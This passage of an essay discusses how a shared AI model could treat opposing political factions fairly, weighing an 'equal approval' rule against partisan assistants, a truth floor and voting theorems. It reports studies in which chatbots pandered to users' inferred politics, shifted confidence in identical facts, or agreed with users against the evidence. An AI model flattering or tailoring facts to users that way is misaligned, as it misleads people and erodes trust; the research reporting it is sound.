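Stray describes maximum equal approval as a quantitative version of Wikipedia's approach to controversy. In an early version of Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, co-founder Jimmy Wales wrote that articles should present ideas so that "both supporters and opponents can agree". He admitted that some ideologues would accept only their own view, and aimed at "essentially rational people" who differ on particular points. Under the policy, editors should describe disputes without taking part in them. It treats whether this can satisfy all the major participants as an empirical question, and gives abortion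 as an example. In early 2001, advocates traded barbs on the abortion page until editors replaced the quarrel with a sympathetic account of each position.

Sanger's essay comes even closer to Stray's rule. He writes that when a text is neutral, all sides agree that they are fairly represented or, failing that, are about equally dissatisfied, as with the (0.3, 0.3) answer.

Wikipedia and Stray differ over how much weight each view gets. Wikipedia's early policy gave views space in proportion to their support among experts or "the concerned parties". *A global standard for Neutral Point of View* (Risker, 2026) presents a proposed baseline for Wikipedias in all languages, under which articles summarise the views found in reliable published sources and editors can't override neutrality by consensus. The sides' approval isn't part of that standard. For example, Sanger says about 9% of Americans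 considered the measles vaccine unsafe. Reliable sources would give that view little room, but under Stray's rule, if the 9% counted as a side at all, their approval would matter as much as the other side's.

Wikipedia's volunteers also settle its wording by argument, so the result can depend on who takes part. Techdirt's *Wikipedia Banned Its Co-Founder Because Its Rules Mostly Work, Actually* (2026) recounts that the site banned Sanger in June 2026 after he recruited outside followers to help change its rules on representing viewpoints. A survey of randomly chosen people on each side would avoid that problem. The policy hasn't satisfied everyone, either. RealClearPolitics' *Wikipedia's War on Neutrality* (2026), which links to an article by Danielle Shapiro in the conservative City Journal, refers to Wikipedia's "well-documented progressive bias". Wikipedia is good evidence that opponents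 can sometimes agree on a description of their dispute, but weaker evidence that a whole faction will keep trusting the source.

### Unequal power

Equal approval treats the factions alike even when one has far more power. Critics of formal equality, such as the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, whom Stray and colleagues cite, argue that equal rules under oppression reproduce the oppression. In Raz's example, the older child wins the quarrel if the father helps both children equally. Similarly, if employers already have lobbyists and newspapers on their side, an answer about the minimum wage that pleases employers and workers equally leaves that advantage in place.

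Stray and colleagues reply that less powerful groups are often minorities, and that their rule gives a small faction as much weight as a large one. This works where the smaller group is also the less powerful one. But in South Africa under apartheid, the minority held power, and the rule would have given its approval as much weight as the majority's. The reply also doesn't address groups too small to count as a side.

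They also argue that favouring one side, even the weaker one, would drive the other away and defeat the purpose of a shared source. This is a good answer if the aim is acceptance, but it doesn't show that the result is just. The weaker side can also leave if it thinks equality favours its opponents.

Finally, Stray and colleagues start from symmetry because people disagree about which side has more power, and a developer that tried to correct for power would have to settle that dispute first. Opponents of abortion may point to the other side's influence in universities and the press, while supporters may point to their opponents' influence in courts and state legislatures. But people also disagree about many things that researchers can measure, such as who has more money or more seats in a legislature. Disagreement is therefore a reason to start from equality, but it doesn't justify keeping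 to equality regardless of the evidence.

The objection is partly mistaken, because the rule equalises approval rather than space. If workers think equal space is unfair to them, they will give such an answer a low score, and the rule will favour one they like better. But that helps whichever faction is harder to please, which may be the powerful one, and it gives raters a reason to exaggerate. People who have learned to expect little may also approve of an answer that gives them little, and their scores would not reveal the problem.

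Stray and colleagues accept that it may sometimes be better to give one side's approval more weight, and they leave those cases to future work. But equal weight is easier to defend for the thousands of disputes that a developer can't study in advance, because any other weighting would require the developer to declare which faction deserves more weight.

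## The case against a single neutral assistant

Some critics of equal approval don't think opposing factions should share an assistant. Others accept a shared assistant but think telling the truth, or meeting certain moral standards, should take priority over winning both sides' approval.

### A patchwork of assistants

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, make the most developed argument for having many assistants. They think much AI safety research assumes, without saying so, that rational people with enough time and information would agree on a single ethics. They reject this "axiom of rational convergence", partly because many disagreements have survived education and long reflection. Borrowing an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, they compare society to a patchwork quilt, in which communities keep their own values and shared institutions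 such as courts and legislatures stitch them together. Opposing parties in a legislature, for example, can pass a law without sharing the same values, as long as they follow the same rules.

Critics argue that an assistant that serves everyone has to suit its least forgiving audience, so it becomes bland. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from an assistant that helps comedians but not from one that answers technical support calls. Leibo and colleagues want communities to shape the assistants they use, within limits set by the wider society. They want users, app developers, platforms and regulators to share authority over those limits. A Catholic diocese could then run an assistant that treats abortion as the taking of a life, and a women's health charity could run one that treats it as ordinary medical care.

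The point about blandness is good, but it is mostly about different uses rather than political disagreement. The comedian and the person calling technical support may well vote for the same party. The quilt metaphor also leaves room for a shared assistant alongside the diocese's and the charity's, because a quilt needs stitches to join its patches. A court serves people who disagree with each other, and an assistant that both sides trusted could do something similar.

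### Openly partisan assistants

People who build partisan assistants usually have a simpler reason: they think the existing ones favor the other side. Gab, a social network with a large far-right following, offers a chatbot called Arya. In a promotional email quoted by Blue Square Alliance, a campaign group critical of Gab, chief executive Andrew Torba boasted that Arya consistently tests as right-wing, "not as a temporary bug, but as a foundational feature". Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* mentions Truth Search, another chatbot from a conservative social media company. Sanger has proposed something similar for Wikipedia. According to DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, he wants parallel articles with declared viewpoints, which might mean separate "pro-life" and "pro-choice" entries on abortion.

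Assistants with a particular political leaning are cheap to make. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, tested two experimental models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, that differed from ordinary chatbots mainly in some extra training on politically skewed text. A developer can also make a single model steerable, so that it takes on whatever viewpoint a user asks for.

The obvious argument for assistants with a declared political slant is user choice. A campaigner against abortion who wants help with a speech may reasonably prefer an assistant that works from her premises to one that keeps reminding her of the other side's. It is also more honest for a developer to declare an assistant's slant than to hide it.

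Developers also have free speech rights. Fisher and colleagues point out that the US Constitution's free speech protections cover companies, and that the Supreme Court's 2024 *NetChoice* decision treated a platform's choices about which posts to carry as protected speech. In *AI's Political Architecture*, the political scientist Andrew Hall observes that AI companies are closer to being authors than social media companies are, which probably strengthens their claim to protection. Governments do test these limits. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* quotes Missouri's attorney general suggesting that chatbots that deceive consumers through "manipulated 'fact-checking'" may break state law. But the right to publish a partisan assistant also covers a neutral one, so it limits what governments may forbid without settling which kind of assistant is better.

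A stronger reason is distrust of a single gatekeeper. If everyone uses one assistant, whoever defines "neutral" for it does so for everyone. The Trump administration's order on federal purchases of AI requires "ideological neutrality", but Brookings notes that it counts concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as ideological. A writer in The New Republic thinks the administration is redefining neutrality to make conservative views the baseline. Conservatives have long suspected technology companies of making liberal views the baseline. With several assistants, a faction could not impose its definition on all of them by winning a single dispute.

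That is a strong argument against a monopoly, but several companies could each try to build a neutral assistant, so it is a weak argument against neutrality. Hall also warns that a few rich owners could control all the partisan assistants, so having them wouldn't necessarily spread power around.

### Whether people want an assistant that agrees with them

Defenders of partisan assistants can also argue that people like being agreed with. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), which proposes research on chatbots that offer several perspectives, cites a finding that users trust and prefer chatbots that flatter them or agree too readily. In the cited work, these chatbots endorsed users' opinions almost 50% more often than other people did when judging the same situation.

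*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) cites early evidence that people act on this preference. On the social network X, Republicans who want a claim checked tend to ask Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI set up to be "not woke", rather than the more neutral chatbot Perplexity. But they may pick Grok for other reasons, such as liking Musk.

Hall's work with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer points the other way. They showed Americans various models' answers to contentious questions and asked about slant and quality. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers judged unslanted much higher in quality than answers slanted towards either party, including their own. People may be more willing to call an answer unslanted if they like it, which would exaggerate the effect. Still, Stray and colleagues also found that replacing an answer that favoured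 a person's own side with a balanced one lowered approval by less than 10% on average. Abortion was an exception, where approval fell by 26% among conservatives. Demand for partisan assistants may therefore be strongest on the issues where factions are furthest apart.

### Losing a shared source of information

The main objection to separate assistants is that they would split the public's sources of information. Stray calls the likely result "congenial filter bubbles". If each side has its own assistant, supporters and opponents of legal abortion may stop agreeing even on how many abortions take place, which would leave them fewer shared facts to argue from. Each person could be content with her own choice even though everyone would have preferred a common source. This problem is related to the economist Amartya Sen's liberal paradox.

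Rozado shares the worry about echo chambers, but he adds that a market where assistants all have the same slant can also split the public into people who treat AI as an authority and people who regard it as a tool of manipulation. A shared assistant prevents fragmentation only if both sides accept it.

There is already evidence that assistants describe the world differently to different people. *AI Pandering* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Grok in long conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, using language models to play users of varied politics who never stated their ideology. In 60–90% of conversations, the chatbot moved towards the user's initial view. The chatbots also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in identical facts. The effect was strongest for users with extreme views, and the users were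 simulated, so the 60–90% range may not match everyday use.

The pattern also varies by company. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared six assistants on five topics. Grok accommodated conservative users but gave liberals centrist answers. On abortion, the newer Grok 4.3 had stopped accommodating liberals but still accommodated conservatives. Claude declined to engage with most users. It engaged more with conservatives but did not adopt their positions. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), an audit of ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions, also found answers that depended on a user's inferred politics.

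User choice doesn't justify this kind of adaptation. People who install Arya choose a right-wing assistant, but a user doesn't choose to have an assistant infer her politics from a question about church and adjust its confidence in vaccines. She also has no way to notice, because she never sees what it tells her neighbour. An adaptive assistant could avoid the problem by asking first, or by changing its tone and examples while keeping its facts the same.

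Other experiments suggest that two partisan assistants can leave their users with much the same facts, provided both get the facts right. He et al. built two chatbots on OpenAI's GPT 5.1 to check political headlines. One searched only left-leaning news outlets and took a left-wing perspective, and the other did the same on the right. In one study, 412 Americans rated their trust in eight headlines, checked four with each chatbot, and rated them again. Trust in false headlines fell and trust in true ones rose, whichever chatbot did the checking. However, when a true headline was politically distant from the reader, confirmation raised trust less if the chatbot was politically distant too.

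Contact with the other side's assistant may even reduce polarization. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) found in five preregistered studies that brief conversations with a chatbot voicing the opposing party's views reduced hostility towards that party. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), participants talked with a chatbot from their own side or the other side, which either agreed or disagreed with them. Polarization fell when the chatbot defied what they expected of its side.

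But in these experiments the researchers chose which chatbot people talked to. Given the choice, many people would probably pick the one from their own side, as Republicans on X seem to. Partisan assistants would probably do the least harm if people consulted more than one and all of them were accurate, but a market doesn't guarantee either condition.

American news media are a partial precedent. Hall cites research showing that in 1870 almost 90% of the urban dailies that covered politics advertised a tie to a party. Papers later began to compete on neutral facts as well. From 1949 to 1987, a federal rule called the Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to present contrasting views on controversial issues, and many people believe that broadcasters responded by avoiding such issues. Partisan cable channels and talk radio later flourished. Neither the partisan market nor the balance requirement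 proved permanent, and this history is only weak evidence about assistants that can tailor their answers to one person at a time.

### A floor beneath approval

Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* that developers should not use people's preferences as the target for AI, however fairly they combine them, because many common preferences are bad. In one international survey, fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe was never justifiable. Worldwide, roughly 30% of adults think a child needs physical punishment to grow up properly. An assistant that accommodated all such values would coach people in bribery.

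They propose a minimum standard, or floor, that no amount of approval can override. The assistant's objective is competence, meaning it solves the user's actual problem. It looks for the most useful answer, which must be accurate, honest and lawful, and refuses if there isn't one. For example, it can write a persuasive sales pitch but can't invent a customer's testimonial. It also can't exaggerate a treatment's chances of working to keep a patient taking it, even if the lie would benefit her.

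Each part of the floor has a test that doesn't depend on what people like. Researchers can score accuracy by whether forecasts come true, and competence by whether a business plan produces a business. They can test honesty by comparing the confidence a model expresses with its internal probabilities. Lawfulness means that rules apply predictably to everyone, so helping someone bribe an official fails the test even where bribery is normal. Kazeev and Phan admit that choosing such tests reflects a particular tradition, but they think a standard that can be checked against reality is still different in kind from a poll.

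Where no outside test shows one side to be correct, as in a choice between economic growth and conservation, Kazeev and Phan think the assistant should present the range of reasonable views. Most of the abortion debate seems to be of this kind, so they could accept a balanced answer as long as neither side's case contained false medical claims.

The floor excludes fewer views than they suggest. They say its commitments keep an assistant from endorsing caste segregation or domestic violence. Yet they also say there is no outside test for values such as gender roles, and someone can defend strict gender roles without stating a falsehood or breaking a law. By their own criterion, this appears to be a legitimate disagreement. A developer who wants to exclude that view must add a moral standard, such as a list of human rights, and defend that standard to factions that reject parts of it.

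### False balance

The climate is warming, and an assistant that gave equal space to both sides of that question would mislead its readers about the evidence. Critics call this false balance, or "both-sidesism". Balance is much better suited to the question of whether governments should tax carbon. Facts matter here too, such as how far a tax would cut emissions and who would pay, but people can agree on all of them and still disagree about how much to ask of poor households today for the sake of people not yet born.

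False balance also occurs outside science. Hall recalls that in February 2024 someone asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini left it to each individual to decide. That question is partly about values, but hardly anyone considers it open. People committed to one side of a live dispute can find a balanced answer just as absurd. A participant in Stray and colleagues' study who read a balanced answer about school vouchers objected that "There are not two sides of this coin". Such complaints were rare, since only 4% of ratings of balanced answers were very low, but they show that which questions a person considers open depends partly on her side.

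Leibo and colleagues would go further and drop most of the distinction between fact and opinion, because communities differ in what they accept as evidence. They still acknowledge that better information can resolve some disagreements. But they leave open the uncomfortable question of whether a community could set up its assistant to deny that the climate is warming.

Stray argues that views that are probably wrong should be included out of respect for the people who hold them. He and his colleagues also argue that a faction shut out of democratic debate is likely to turn against democracy, and that silence won't stop an idea from spreading once it has enough supporters to cause a controversy. They make exceptions, such as for incitement to imminent violence.

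### Whether approval tracks truth

A rule based on approval can select a false answer. Suppose an assistant is asked whether the climate is warming. People who accept that it is give "yes, it is" a score of 0.9, while people who doubt it give 0.3. "No, it isn't" gets 0.1 from the first group and 0.8 from the second. "Scientists are divided" is false, but it gets 0.5 from both. No answer scores higher than another with both groups, so all three are on the Pareto frontier, and maximum equal approval selects "scientists are divided."

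Stray and colleagues have two replies. First, they argue that most live disputes involve values, because even quarrels about facts tend to be about which sources deserve trust. They chose all 20 issues in their study for this reason, and they give carbon taxes as an example of such a dispute. Second, they hope that people will rate misleading arguments from the other side lower, which would move the point of equal approval away from the side that is misleading them. They present this as a hypothesis for future research to test.

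In the example, people who accept the evidence would presumably resent being told that scientists are divided. If they lowered their score for that false answer from 0.5 to 0.2, the result would depend on how the rule measures imbalance. A rule that minimizes the gap between the two sides' scores would still select the false answer, with a gap of 0.3. But a rule that maximizes the lower of the two scores would now select the true answer, because its lower score is 0.3 and the false answer's is 0.2.

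Stray and colleagues cite some indirect support for the mechanism from research on crowd-sourced fact-checking, where political motives helped more than they hindered, apparently because partisans are keen to catch the other side's errors. But the mechanism works only if somebody recognises the error. Kazeev and Phan note that most people in rich countries underestimate the share of the world's children who are vaccinated, and if both factions share a misconception, neither will mark down an answer that repeats it. A study by He and colleagues found that incorrect fact-checks also shifted people's trust in headlines, so readers often fail to notice when an assistant is wrong. People who doubt that the climate is warming will also sincerely mark down a correct answer that says it is.

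Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite an international survey in which people asked for truthfulness from AI more often than for anything else. Their experiments show that people can want truthful answers without enjoying them. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini several personas, including an "objective" one that put accuracy ahead of agreement, a "hard-sycophantic" one that agreed with users even against the facts, and a baseline with no special instructions. On a test in which a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective persona was accurate 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the hard-sycophantic persona 8.7%.

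Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policies, including a ban on single-use plastics, with one of the personas, and ran a separate study in which people got feedback on their emails. Participants rated the objective persona as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and less trustworthy than the baseline. They rated the sycophantic personas no better than the baseline, but they also gave no lower ratings to a persona that was wrong most of the time under pressure.

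This finding is a reason for caution about using satisfaction as a measure of truth, but it doesn't refute Stray's hypothesis. The policy discussions had no correct answers, and the accuracy scores came from a separate test, so participants weren't choosing between a true answer and a false one. They may simply have disliked being contradicted. Each participant also rated an assistant that was talking only to them. Under maximum equal approval, both factions judge the same text, and flattery that pleases one will usually annoy the other.

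An assistant can combine truth with approval by first discarding inaccurate answers, then looking for equal approval among the rest. Rozado recommends roughly this, with accuracy on facts and neutrality between lawful values. This approach would change little on carbon taxes, but on warming it would rule out the claim that scientists are divided. A careful writer might then raise the doubters' score for the true answer from 0.3 to 0.4 by adding that the evidence doesn't by itself settle what governments should do. The doubters would still disapprove on balance, although they might accept the assistant for its answers on other subjects.

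Somebody also has to decide which answers are inaccurate, which brings back the distrust of gatekeepers. Kazeev and Phan propose that developers publish each version of the floor with reasons and let the public, researchers and regulators challenge it. Hall wants companies to document when an assistant states a conclusion and when it stays neutral, but he doesn't want one group of experts to decide for every company what counts as evidence. Such openness would do more to help people who distrust a company's motives than people who distrust the scientists whose evidence the company relies on.

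## Whether voting theorems rule out a shared assistant

Any procedure that picks an answer from many people's ratings is a kind of voting rule. Maximum equal approval is one, and so is preference training, in which raters' choices between answers work as votes. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of such rules. Its best-known theorems show that they all have defects, and some writers conclude that no AI model can suit everybody.

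### Arrow's theorem

Suppose three people rank three ways an assistant could respond when someone asks whether abortion should be legal. It could argue for legal abortion, give a balanced answer or refuse to answer.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | argument | balanced answer | refusal |
| Ben | balanced answer | refusal | argument |
| Carol | refusal | argument | balanced answer |

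Carol wants the assistant to stay out of politics, but if it must speak, she would rather it argued for one side than gave a balanced answer. Ann and Carol prefer the argument to the balanced answer, Ann and Ben prefer the balanced answer to the refusal, and Ben and Carol prefer the refusal to the argument. Whatever the assistant does, two of the three would rather it did something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

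In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a much more general result about rules that turn individual rankings into one collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions that no rule can meet together when there are more than two options:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
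- Weak Pareto: if everybody prefers one option to another, the collective ranking agrees.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose preferences always prevail.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

One proof uses the same cycle. A group is decisive if the collective ranking puts one option above another whenever all the group's members do. By weak Pareto, the whole population is decisive. Suppose any decisive group is split in two, with one part ranking the options as Ann does, the other as Ben does, and everyone outside the group as Carol does. Both parts prefer the balanced answer to the refusal, so the collective ranking puts the balanced answer higher. If it also puts the argument above the refusal, Ann's part has prevailed alone, since everyone else prefers the refusal. If it doesn't, it must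 put the balanced answer above the argument, and Ben's part has prevailed alone, since everyone else prefers the argument. Independence and a further step, omitted here, show that a part that prevails alone on one pair of options is decisive on every pair. So any decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller one, and repeated splitting ends with a single person, the dictator.

### Mishra's argument

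In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applied this theorem to preference training, in which raters rank a model's outputs and the developer combines their rankings. The combined ranking can avoid cycles and satisfy weak Pareto and independence only if one rater is a dictator. Mishra adds that non-dictatorship is a weak requirement, because a rule that gave two raters all the power would meet it and still be undemocratic.

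In one of Mishra's examples, the choice of voting rule changes which output wins. Thirty percent of raters rank three outputs 1-2-3, 45% rank them 2-3-1 and 25% rank them 3-1-2. If the output with the most first choices wins, output 2 wins with 45%. If the developer instead eliminates the output with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes, output 1 wins with 55%. (Mishra's text swaps the two winners.) Two companies with identical raters could therefore train different models by using different rules, and Mishra sensibly wants developers to publish theirs.

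Mishra then uses a theorem by Amartya Sen to argue that no model trained in this way can respect every user's private preferences. Mishra concludes that universal alignment is impossible and that developers should build models for particular groups, which would support having a separate assistant for each faction.

Fairness of outcome isn't among the conditions in Arrow's theorem. A dictator can choose fairly, and a rule that violates independence of irrelevant alternatives need not treat anyone unfairly. But people still read the theorem more broadly. For example, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, infer from it that no debate between AI agents can guarantee a fair outcome.

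### Rankings and acceptance

For opposing factions to accept an answer on abortion, each has to find it good enough, but they don't have to produce a joint ranking of all the alternatives. That difference alone doesn't avoid Arrow's impossibility theorem, because a similar theorem covers rules that only pick a winner, as *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes.

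The more important difference is that a ranking doesn't show which responses are good enough. Carol might rate the refusal 0.9, the argument 0.8 and the balanced answer 0.7, and accept all three. Or she might rate them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and accept none. Her ranking is the same in both cases. If Ann and Ben also give ratings as high as Carol's first set, all three people accept every response, even though their preferences still form a cycle. A theorem that uses only rankings gives the same result in all these cases, so it can't show that acceptance is impossible.

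Arrow's theorem also covers every possible set of preferences, and it implies only that each rule breaks a condition for some of them. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, complain that worst-case results of this kind can rule out methods that work well on realistic data. A developer can survey people's preferences on a single question, but an assistant faces thousands of questions, and the developer has to choose its rule before knowing what people think about most of them. Arrow gave the same reason for requiring a rule to handle every possible set of preferences. The developer should therefore expect some cases where the assistant's rule breaks one of the conditions.

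The large differences between an assistant's options and candidates in an election do little to avoid the problems raised by voting theorems. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) points out that the alternatives in AI training are settings of a model's many parameters, which makes the classical results hard to apply. Someone who likes one text will also tend to like a near copy of it, so some combinations of preferences are unlikely. But a typical proof of Arrow's theorem needs people's rankings to vary freely over only three options, and an argument, a balanced answer and a refusal differ enough for people to rank them in any order. Using only a sample of users as raters doesn't avoid the problem either, because *Representative Social Choice* proves Arrow-like theorems for decisions based on samples.

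The theorem even has versions for one fixed set of preferences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, these replace independence with the condition that if people divide over one pair of options exactly as they divide over another, the rule must treat the two pairs alike. A developer has a good reason to reject this condition. Suppose supporters of legal abortion prefer the true answer to the false one on one medical question, and the false answer to the true one on another, while opponents have the reverse preferences on both. The condition would forbid the developer to choose the true answer to both questions.

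### Caring what other people read

Sen's theorem concerns private choices, such as the colour of one's own walls. He proved that no rule can handle all possible preferences, follow any preference that everyone shares, and give at least two people the final say over at least one private matter each.

The trouble arises when people care about each other's choices. Suppose an assistant can show a persuasive essay for legal abortion to Ruth, to Sam or to neither. Ruth opposes abortion and would prefer that neither of them read it. If one of them must, she would rather read it herself, because it would only strengthen Sam's views. Sam supports legal abortion. He would most like Ruth to read the essay, and would rather read it himself than have neither of them read it. If Ruth decides what she reads, "neither" ranks above "Ruth reads it". If Sam decides what he reads, "Sam reads it" ranks above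 "neither". But both prefer "Ruth reads it" to "Sam reads it", which completes a cycle.

In practice, an assistant would let each of them choose whether to read the essay. Sam would read it and Ruth wouldn't, although both would have preferred that Ruth read it and Sam didn't. Neither seems to have a reason to stop using the assistant over this. But people might reject an assistant if they cared strongly enough about what others read. Someone who thinks abortion is killing, for example, may object to what an assistant tells strangers, however well it treats her.

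Mishra's example doesn't produce the paradox. Two raters rank three statements about a political party: that it is fascist, that it isn't, and that the matter is complicated. Rater A ranks them "complicated", "fascist", "not fascist". Rater B ranks them "not fascist", "complicated", "fascist". If A decides between "fascist" and "complicated", and B between "not fascist" and "complicated", the result is "not fascist" first, "complicated" second and "fascist" last. This ranking is consistent and respects the raters' only shared preference, "complicated" over "fascist". There would be a contradiction only if both raters preferred "fascist" to "not fascist".

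A shared assistant's statements to everyone about a party are also hardly a private matter. Mishra has a better example, a student who doesn't want to encounter racist language in class, but a personal setting could prevent much of that. The claim that any model trained on human feedback "will be misaligned with every user in some dimension" doesn't follow from Sen's theorem, which shows a conflict only for some sets of preferences, not for all users.

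### What ratings cost

Maximum equal approval avoids Arrow's theorem by using ratings, which Arrow deliberately left out. He thought "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another. List reports in *Social Choice Theory* that Sen instead concluded from the theorem that rankings contain too little information for satisfactory social choices, and that comparing people's welfare can be justified.

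A developer that compares ratings from both sides has to assume that a rating means roughly the same thing on each. Suppose opponents of abortion tick "agree" only for an answer they would recommend to a friend, while supporters tick it for any answer that doesn't offend them. If both sides then give an answer the same score, the opponents are more satisfied with it. Researchers could look for such differences by asking both sides to rate answers about cooking, though people who distrust AI might give those answers lower ratings too.

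Acceptance requires less comparison between people. Ruth judges whether an answer is fair enough to use by her own standard, which needn't match Sam's. A developer that wanted 70% of each faction to accept an answer could count the people who do, as in Stray's first version of the rule, without deciding whether Ruth approves as strongly as Sam does.

Equal approval can also violate independence if the developer tests only a few answers. Suppose it tests a refusal that scores 0.4 with both sides and an essay for legal abortion that scores 0.6 with supporters and 0.3 with opponents. The refusal wins because its scores are equal. The developer then tests a well-written essay against abortion that scores 0.45 with supporters and 0.9 with opponents. Both sides prefer this essay to the refusal, so the refusal is no longer on the Pareto frontier. The essay for legal abortion now wins because the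 gap between its scores is 0.3, compared with 0.45 for the other essay. Adding an answer that opponents strongly approve of has changed the winner from the refusal to the answer they like least. Maximising the lower score would avoid this problem, as it does with other gaps in the frontier.

The ratings may depend on what other answers people have seen. Stray and colleagues showed each participant one answer per issue, so nobody compared a balanced answer with an essay arguing for their own side. Someone who uses a partisan assistant can make that comparison every day, and may rate the balanced answer lower than the participants did.

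### Strategic ratings

People can also rate dishonestly. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that pick one winner from people's rankings without using chance. If at least three options can win under such a rule, either one person always decides or some voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting her preferences. Gibbard also proved a broader version that covers ratings. It shows that a voter's best ballot sometimes depends on what she expects others to do, unless one person decides or only two outcomes are possible.

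Under equal approval, a side can get a better answer by seeming harder to please. On the city driving charge, the two scores add up to 1.4 along the frontier, so honest ratings give each side 0.7. Suppose side 1 takes 0.1 off every rating. The reported scores are now equal when *s*₁ − 0.1 = *s*₂, and since *s*₁ + *s*₂ = 1.4, the true scores are 0.75 for side 1 and 0.65 for side 2. The developer sees 0.65 from both sides and thinks the answer is perfectly fair.

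In general, if side 1 lowers its ratings by *d*, its true score rises by *d*/2 and side 2's falls by the same amount. With *d* = 0.4, the true scores are 0.9 and 0.5, so side 1 gets the answer that takes its side. The arithmetic is the same if side 1 is honest but rates more strictly, and the developer can't tell from the ratings alone which is happening.

If side 2 does the same, the two distortions cancel and the answer again scores 0.7 for each side. But the reported scores are still too low. If both sides subtract 0.3, an answer they both like appears to score only 0.4, and a developer that required at least 0.5 would wrongly conclude that the factions couldn't share an answer.

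A single rater has little influence on the result. Stray and colleagues collected roughly 90 ratings from each side for every type of answer on each issue, so one person who drops a single step on their five-point scale lowers her side's average by less than 0.003. Their participants also had little reason to exaggerate, because no assistant's behaviour depended on the results. Raters would have more reason to exaggerate if a developer announced that ratings would determine its assistant's answers, and a campaign group could then tell its members to mark harshly. Choosing raters at random would make such a campaign harder to organise, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to exaggerate.

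### Medians and vetoes

Some rules give people no reason to exaggerate, at least when preferences have a simple structure. Preferences are single-peaked when the options lie along a line and each person has a favourite point on it, liking options less the further they are from that point in either direction. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black proved that with such preferences and an odd number of voters, majority voting gives a ranking without cycles. The top option is the favourite of the median voter, the one in the middle when voters line up by their favourites.

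Suppose answers on abortion differ only in how much space they give to the case for legal abortion. If 60 people want 80% and 41 want 20%, the median voter wants 80%, so the majority gets the answer it wants and the other 41 may well reject it. Black's median voter theorem therefore rules out cycles here, but it doesn't guarantee an answer that the smaller faction will accept.

The economist Hervé Moulin's idea of phantom voters, imaginary voters whose preferences the rule fixes in advance, can help. If each faction counts as one voter, with its median member's favourite, and the rule adds a phantom who wants 50%, the three favourites are 80%, 20% and 50%, and the median is 50%. If supporters of legal abortion pretend to want 100%, they gain nothing because the median is still 50%, whereas the average would have risen from 50% to about 57%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that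 Moulin used phantoms to characterise a class of voting rules that nobody can manipulate.

The developer still has to decide where to place the phantom, and a faction can dispute that choice like any other baseline. Real answers also vary in tone, length and choice of facts, and majority cycles can easily return when people care about more than one of these. Carol's favourite, a refusal, isn't on the line. Some evidence suggests that deliberation can bring people's preferences closer to single-peaked, but people who use the same chatbot don't usually deliberate together.

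Another of Moulin's ideas, the proportional veto core, doesn't require the options to lie on a line. It lets each group veto a share of the options slightly smaller than its share of the population. A group of *t* people out of *n* can veto ⌈*mt*/*n*⌉ − 1 of *m* options, where the brackets mean rounding up. A group blocks an option if it could veto that option, and others if necessary, and leave only options that all its members prefer to it. The core consists of the options that no group blocks, and Moulin proved in 1981 that there is always at least one.

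Suppose there are ten possible answers on abortion, numbered from most favourable to legal abortion (1) to least favourable (10). Sixty supporters can veto five answers and forty opponents can veto three. The supporters veto 6 to 10 and the opponents veto 1 to 3, so answers 4 and 5 remain. If the developer counted the factions equally, each could veto four, and answers 5 and 6 would remain.

This protects the opponents from their three worst answers, which majority voting doesn't do. They still might not accept what remains, since they might dislike all ten. The developer could also weaken their veto by offering many similar answers. If nine of the ten were versions of the same essay for legal abortion, the opponents could strike out only three of them. A group of ten people or fewer would have no veto.

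### Majorities that contradict themselves

All these rules settle one question at a time, which can cause trouble when questions are linked. In the discursive dilemma, each person's views are consistent but the majority's are not:

| | A fetus has a right to life | If so, the law should ban abortion | The law should ban abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | yes | yes | yes |
| Eli | yes | no | no |
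| Fay | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Eli thinks that even a right to life doesn't oblige a woman to sustain another life with her body. Fay thinks such a right would oblige her to, but denies that a fetus has it. An assistant that adopted the majority position on each question would assert both premises and deny the conclusion that follows from them. Christian List and the philosopher Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that, for linked questions like these, no procedure that treats all people alike and all propositions alike can always avoid such results.

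The dilemma matters for an assistant that takes positions. An assistant that instead reports people's positions can truthfully tell users that most people accept each premise and most reject the conclusion, and it can explain how Dana, Eli and Fay each reason.

However, the same problem could arise if a developer let the public vote on the assistant's rules. Majorities might agree that the assistant should state settled facts plainly and that it is a settled fact that a certain abortion drug is safe, yet vote against letting the assistant say so plainly. The developer would have to follow either the votes on the premises or the vote on the conclusion, and one faction would probably suspect that it chose the option that suited the other side.

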